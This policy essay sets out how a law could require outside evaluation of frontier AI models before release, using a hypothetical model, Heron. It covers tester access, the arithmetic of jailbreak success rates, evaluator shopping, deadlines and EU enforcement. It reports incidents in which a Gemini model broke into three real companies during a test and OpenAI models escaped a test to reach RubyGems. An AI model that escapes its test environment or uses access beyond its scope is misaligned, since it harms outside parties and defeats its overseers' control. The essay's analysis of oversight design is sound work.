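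The index would also reflect models crossing declared danger thresholds and how fast scores on standard agent tests were rising. When the index rose quickly, companies would have to test more, isolate their models from networks or deploy them more slowly. These requirements would relax when the index fell. Officials could depart from the index but would have to explain why in public. They would also look for links between companies, such as the same jailbreak working on two companies' models.

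The index could miss the kind of industry-wide change it is supposed to detect, because its formula measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leaders. If every company doubled the autonomy of its models at the same time, the scores wouldn't change. The test results might reveal the increase, but measuring autonomy and reach on a fixed scale would be simpler.

The index would also be slow to reflect changes, because it averages past growth. Suppose it averages over six months, and the doubling time suddenly falls from eight months to four. Three months later, the index would show a doubling time of about 5.3 months. It would take the full six months to show four, and by then the measure it tracks would have grown 2.8-fold. Mehta partly addresses this delay by letting a single dangerous test result tighten the rules immediately.

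Mehta's paper contains no experiments. Nobody has shown that two officials would give the same model similar scores for autonomy and reach, or that the index rises before danger does. Companies would have reasons to understate their scores, and Mehta proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits to prevent this. He assumes that major laboratories will obey the rules, and he discusses the objection that the numbers could give false assurance. He also warns that a government could use the reporting system to coerce companies it disliked.

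Mehta wants to test the system in exercises, such as a simulated theft of a model, and measure how quickly the right people respond. These exercises would test the response but not the index. Researchers could test the index more easily by calculating it for 2024 to 2026 and checking whether it rose before Mythos Preview appeared. The people scoring autonomy and reach would have to use only what was known at the time.

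### Checking indicators against what happened

A regulator can do the same with its own indicators if it records predictions in advance, as suggested earlier for cyber tests, notes its confidence in each and leaves them unchanged. The rule has to be fixed beforehand because signals that look good on old data can fail on new models, as several did in Howe's experiments.

Dangerous models that the screen clears will be the hardest errors to find. The office fully evaluates only the models the screen flags, so it learns about false alarms but not about missed dangers. It could also fully evaluate a random sample of cleared models, but few of those are dangerous. In the screening example, the office clears about 29 models a year, of which 0.4 on average are dangerous. If it fully evaluated 5 of the 29 at random each year, it would find a missed danger about once in 15 years.

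The office would learn faster by predicting scores than by waiting for disasters. It could use each quick screen to predict how many steps of a practice network the model will complete in a full evaluation, then check the prediction for every flagged model and a sample of the cleared ones. It could also retest some models a year later with the best tools available at that point. If the models regularly do much better the second time, the original tests were too weak, and the office should lower its alert thresholds by at least the size of the improvement.

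Real harm is the most important check on the indicators and the easiest to misread. In early October 2026, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, linked to an Epoch AI analysis indicating that cyber incidents had been flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. A regulator checking its indicators that week might have concluded that the tests exaggerated the danger. By the end of the month, after a wave of critical software flaws called "Black October", Lambert (2026) was reconsidering his own view of the danger in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. But defenders may have found the newly disclosed flaws and be repairing them, so the wave doesn't prove that attackers had gained. The regulator should decide before release which outcomes it will count and for how long, and count successful attacks separately from disclosed flaws.

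## What a duty to evaluate before release would require

Besides choosing what triggers an evaluation, legislators have to settle who must do what, by when, and what happens if someone is late. For example, suppose a developer plans to release a model called Heron on 1 June, under a law that requires an outside evaluation first. Heron's predecessor completed 12 of the 20 steps in the practice network from the opening section, and the developer expects Heron to do better.

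### Notice and delivery

The developer must first tell the regulator about Heron. In the EU, the duty to notify depends on training compute, so the Commission may hear of a model months before it has a release date. A testing office needs a second notice once there is a date, because it has to book specialists and set up its tests. With 60 days' notice, the office would hear on 2 April about Heron's planned release. The notice should include the release date, the tools Heron will be able to use, the developer's test results so far, and whether the developer intends to publish the parameters.

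Legislators must also define "release". If the word covers only general sale, the developer could give Heron to thousands of "preview" customers in April without breaking the law. A better definition would cover access by anyone outside the company, except the evaluators and any defenders the regulator has approved.

On 1 May the developer delivers a near-final version. Testing a later version would give more accurate results but leave less time for repairs. The law could also require an unfinished version in April, so that testers can get their software working. The developer should supply a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. An inspector can then check in June that the model on sale is the one the testers examined.

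If the law allows 30 days for the evaluation, that period should start only when the developer has delivered everything. Otherwise the developer could hand over Heron on 1 May and the supporting documents on 25 May, leaving testers less than a week to use them.

### What the testers need

Testers need one version of Heron with its safeguards removed and another with the safeguards planned for release. Suppose the version without safeguards completes 18 of the 20 steps and the other refuses to start. Testers who saw only the refusal couldn't tell Heron from a model that was bad at hacking, and wouldn't know what a thief could do with a stolen copy. If they tested only the version without safeguards, they would know that Heron can break into a network, but not whether a customer could get it to.

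Testers also have to attack the safeguards many times. If disguised requests get through 3 per cent of the time, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a

1 − 0.97^50 = 0.78, or 78 per cent,

chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer cuts the rate to 0.1 per cent, the attacker's chance falls to about 5 per cent. A tester who tried ten requests would probably see no difference between the two.

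| What testers get | What they can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Heron without safeguards | What a thief, or a user who gets round the safeguards, could do |
| Heron with the planned filters and monitoring | What an ordinary customer could get it to do |
| Plenty of computing time, and good tools | Whether a low score reflects the model or a weak test |
| Permission to fine-tune | Whether a little extra training restores a blocked ability |
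| The model's written reasoning and internal activity | Whether it recognised the test |
| Developer documents, including poor results and incident records | Where to look first, and what the developer already knows |

Fine-tuning access is essential if the developer will publish Heron's parameters, because anyone could then train the refusals away. It matters less if customers can only send the model questions.

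Computing time is cheap compared with skilled staff. UK AISI paid about $85 per attempt with Claude Opus 4.5. At that price, ten attempts on each of five practice networks would cost 10 × 5 × $85 = $4,250. Even if Heron cost 20 times as much to run, the bill would be $85,000, so a developer has little excuse for limiting its testers' computing time.

Legislators would be unwise to put the whole list in a statute, because testing methods change every few months. They could instead give evaluators a right to whatever access they need to answer the questions set by law, let the regulator publish the current list, and provide a way to settle disputes within days.

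### Security during the tests

The version of Heron without safeguards is more dangerous than the one on sale, so the law must protect it from theft and stop it from doing harm during the tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes how Google in September joined OpenAI and Anthropic in reporting an accident during testing. A Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test by finding information online and guessing login details that it believed were within the scope of the test.

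Evaluators need a network with no route to the internet, staff who watch the test and can stop it, and records that the model can't alter. The law should also specify who pays if a test harms an outsider. Whoever controls the test network seems the right party to pay, because that organisation can prevent such accidents.

Testing Heron on the developer's own machines makes theft of its parameters less likely, but the developer may see the test questions and train its next model on them. Moving the parameters to a government site protects the questions but creates another copy to steal. For most tests, the developer could keep the parameters, and the law could forbid it to store or study the testers' requests. Classified tests would need an approved government facility and staff with security clearances.

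Evaluators also need instructions for handling what they discover. If Heron finds a weakness in widely used cryptography, its testers should know in advance which agency to tell.

### Who should do the testing

Officials could test Heron themselves, license private bodies to do it, or let the developer hire an evaluator. The bills before Congress differ on whether government or independent evaluators should do the testing.

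| Evaluator | Who pays | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US taxpayers | Can use classified tests and compare companies | Small, and increasingly close to the White House |
| UK AISI | British taxpayers | Larger budget; publishes some findings | Works by agreement, and Washington could shut it out |
| Federally funded research centre | US taxpayers | Secure facilities and no developer money | Already works for the agencies that set the benchmark |
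| Licensed private body | Usually the developer | Can expand as demand grows | Needs developers' fees and, for some tests, clearances |
| Evaluator the developer chooses freely | The developer | Fast, and already knows the company | The developer can replace a strict one |

CAISI has the best access to secrets, but its independence is in doubt. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the old name is still in use. The center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the government had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

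Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to White House science office head Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Some people hope this will bring the centre more attention and money, but critics quoted by ABC News fear that political staff could soften its findings to please the industry. A law could reduce this risk by giving CAISI's director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish a version of every finding.

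UK AISI would be hard for the White House to influence, but it has no legal power to demand access to an American model. Another order like the one against Anthropic in June could lock British testers out halfway through an evaluation. UK AISI is therefore more useful as a second evaluator than as the only one under an American law.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres for the classified cyber tests, and these centres do not depend on developers' money. The Federation compares its plan with FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which agencies make the decisions after outside assessors report. It sees the centres' existing contracts with the security agencies as an advantage, but those contracts also give the centres a reason not to embarrass the agencies whose benchmark they would be checking.

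Private evaluators raise the problem of shopping for a lenient one. Suppose Heron is a borderline case and any competent evaluator has a 30 per cent chance of clearing it. A developer that can hire three, one after another, and submit only the best report has a

1 − 0.7^3 = 0.66, or 66 per cent,

chance of getting a favourable report, if the evaluators judge independently. None of them has to be dishonest for this to work. Over time, developers' choices would also steer business towards whichever firms cleared the most models.

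The simplest remedy is for the regulator to choose the evaluator, perhaps by lot from a licensed list, and pay it with a fixed fee collected from the developer. If developers keep the choice, they should have to register each evaluator before work starts and submit every report, including unfinished ones. The regulator could also retest a random sample of models that private evaluators had cleared. Evaluators should not sell other services to the companies they test, and their staff should have to wait before taking jobs there. Because the field has so few skilled people, a short ban on such moves would be more realistic than a long one.

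### The auditors due by 31 December

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised to hire outside auditors. They signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September and agreed dates with his AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments, which the White House published on X.

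By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the roadmaps will cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that the companies will deal with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum.

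These dates make the accord more concrete, and a reporter can check on 1 January whether each company has named an auditor. But they don't provide most of what Heron's evaluation would need. Each company picks its own auditor and only has to hire one by the deadline. Stan notes that no date is set for finishing an audit. Faisal reports no clear penalty for missing a deadline and no definition of the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor. An auditor could therefore start work in January, see only what the company chose to show, and report after several new models had gone on sale.

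The accord could still help a later law, because by the time Congress acted, several firms might have experience working inside the leading developers. But those developers would have chosen and paid the firms from the start, so a regulator should not license them automatically.

### Money, staff and the 30 days

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. It has also lost staff, and its last two directors left within months of each other, the first after only days in the job.

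A rough estimate shows what the duty would cost. Assume that developers release 20 frontier models a year and that each needs 15 working days from each of four teams, covering hacking, biology, loss of control and safeguards. That is 20 × 4 × 15 = 1,200 team-days. A team that works 220 days a year can't do more than 220 of them, so the office needs about 5.5 teams. With five people in each, at $400,000 a person including equipment and secure premises, the cost is

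5.5 × 5 × $400,000 = $11 million a year.

This already exceeds CAISI's budget, even if releases are spread evenly through the year. If three developers submitted models in the same week, CAISI would need 12 teams, or $24 million. Designing new tests, retesting updated models and reviewing internal use would add to the cost. With $100 million a year, ten times its present budget, CAISI could do all of this and pay enough to compete for staff. Congress would have to provide the money well before the duty began, because the shortage of experienced testers would take time to ease even with more funding.

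The 30-day limit in President Trump's executive order allows about 21 working days. If the four teams work at the same time and each needs 15 working days, six remain for writing up, corrections and the decision. This is tight but possible if nothing unexpected happens. SecureBio's biology-only review of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days.

Unexpected results take longer to check, and one of Mythos Preview's cryptographic results took a month. Company-wide studies like METR's at Anthropic and laboratory trials with novices take months. So 30 days could be the normal limit for tests that already exist, while slower studies run separately on the developer's recent models.

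A fixed 30-day review would delay each release by a month at most, and it would not necessarily make releases less frequent, because a company can train its next model while testers examine the current one. Developers will say that a month is still a long time in their industry. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, a successor in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so a 30-day review of each would have filled about two-fifths of the time between them. Developers can shorten the delay by delivering a near-final version before they finish their own checks.

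### The finding and the decision

The evaluators should finish with a written finding that answers questions fixed in advance. For Heron, these might be whether it reaches the capability threshold without safeguards, how often a determined user can get round the safeguards, and what the evaluators could not check. They should also record which versions they tested, how much computing time they used and where they disagreed.

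The developer could have three working days to correct factual errors and mark trade secrets, but it should have no power to edit the conclusions. The regulator would then publish a version without attack methods or trade secrets and keep the full version for itself and any court.

After an evaluation, an official who did not conduct it should decide what happens next, because the decision requires judgments about matters that test results don't cover, such as how much hospitals would gain from early access. But the official should have to base the decision on the evaluator's finding and give reasons. No law required this of those who suspended Fable 5 in June.

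One workable set of outcomes would be this:

| Decision | When it fits | Time limit | How the developer can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | Low ability, or safeguards that withstand attack | None | Not needed |
| Add safeguards | A weakness the developer can fix | Ten working days to retest the repair | Ask for a second evaluator |
| Limit access | Dangerous ability that defenders can use | 90 days, renewable on new evidence | Tribunal |
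| Delay | Evidence still unclear | 30 days, once | Tribunal |
| Block | Risk of catastrophe that safeguards don't control | 90 days, renewable on new evidence | Court hearing within ten working days |

Heron completed 18 steps without safeguards, and 3 per cent of disguised requests got past the safeguards. The regulator would probably let approved defenders use it at once and ask for better filters before general release. If the developer cut the rate to 0.1 per cent in a week and testers confirmed this in three days, customers would get Heron about ten days late. If the developer had planned to publish the parameters, better filters would not help, because users could remove the filters, and the regulator would have to choose between delaying publication and blocking it.

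An appeal has to be fast to be useful to a company whose competitors release a new model every few months. The judges would need security clearances and independent technical advice, since much of the evidence might be secret. During the appeal, a closed model could stay in limited use, but a developer should not be able to publish a model's parameters.

Time limits on blocking a release matter as much as appeals. If a block expires unless officials produce new evidence, they have to look at the model again. Without an expiry date, a block could last because nobody wanted to take responsibility for lifting it.

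### When the deadline passes

Suppose 31 May arrives and the biology team hasn't finished. The law must say whether the developer may release Heron the next day.

Other fields of law differ on whether a company may proceed if the government hasn't finished its review in time. In the US, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by demanding more information, but must go to court to stop the merger. In the EU, a merger counts as approved if the European Commission misses its deadline. A company can't sell a new medicine in the US until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, even if the agency is late.

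OpenAI's blueprint resembles the European merger rule and has the weakness Khan identified. The rule for medicines is safer for the public, but under it an underfunded office could hold back a harmless model indefinitely.

The default when an evaluation runs late should depend on whether anyone can undo the release. For Heron, the regulator could get one extension if it published its reasons, and the developer could offer the model to approved users in the meantime. If the extension ran out, the developer could put Heron on general sale unless the regulator persuaded a court to stop it. If Heron then turned out to be dangerous, a court would be slow to help, but the developer could switch the model off. Openly released parameters can't be recalled, so the developer would have to wait for a finding before releasing them, and could ask the court to appoint another evaluator if the first kept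 missing its deadlines.

If the developer answers questions late or supplies a broken version, the days lost should not count towards the limit. Both sides would need a shared log of requests and replies, since each will have a reason to blame the other for delays.

### Testing Heron again

By September the developer has improved Heron several times. The testers can't fully evaluate every change, but if they ignored all of the changes, they would miss improvements like the one in the newer version of Mythos Preview.

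A quick comparison of each update with the version already tested could identify the important changes. If five developers each make 12 notable updates a year and each comparison takes a team two days, the comparisons would take 5 × 12 × 2 = 120 team-days a year. Ten full retests at 60 team-days each would add 600 team-days, half the original workload, which is a good reason to limit retests to the risks that have changed.

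Changes such as removing a filter, publishing the parameters or giving the model powerful new tools should require a retest whatever the comparison shows. Developers would also have to report serious incidents between tests, because an incident may show that the original finding was wrong.

### What EU law already demands

The EU comes closest to imposing such a duty, with rules already in force, but it leaves most of the testing to developers. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model as a hostile user would. Providers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

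The Code of Practice sets out the duties in detail. Developers can show that they comply by signing it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, or they can meet the same duties another way. Its safety chapter requires signatories to run light tests at set points during development and to complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market.

Signatories must also use qualified independent evaluators unless the new model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they search early and find nobody suitable. The Code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 working days, about as long as the six American companies had to hire their auditors. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are so scarce, but it also lets a developer go without one if it offers terms that no good evaluator would accept.

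A developer that has signed the Code must give the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, a report on the model by the time of release. The full report may come up to 15 working days later if the developer is acting in good faith and has sent an interim one. The public could therefore get Heron on 1 June, and the AI Office could receive the full report about three weeks later. Nobody in government would have to test Heron or approve it before release. For its most capable models, the developer must normally update the report at least every six months.

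The AI Office has more power after a model is released. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, fine developers and require them to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A recall would have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. A developer can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

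### How the AI Office has used its powers

So far, the office has mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Soares reports that the office asked how companies protect their models, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

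In October the Commission disclosed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The Act lets the office evaluate a model itself when documents are not enough, but there is no public sign yet that it has done so, fined anyone or restricted a model.

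The office has few people for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* counted 40 staff working on AI safety earlier in the year, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36. That is more than the rough estimate of 27 testers for Heron's regulator, but the European staff also have to enforce the rules. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, told Soares that the office has the legal powers but needs political backing, resources and expertise.

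Lawyers also disagree about how far those powers reach. The Commission says the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, points out that the Act is a product law built around putting products on the market, so it is unclear how the office can act on a model still in testing. In OpenAI's May incident, for example, models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit the report the Act required. An American law could avoid this dispute by explicitly covering models from the start of training.

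Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warns that if a law acts on one model at a time, a company can answer a restriction by saying that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. He suggests that regulators spell out the remedies they can demand, such as disconnecting a developer's test models from the internet until it fixes the safety problem. If Heron escaped from a badly isolated test network, its successor could too, so a regulator's order should apply to the network and every model the developer runs on it.
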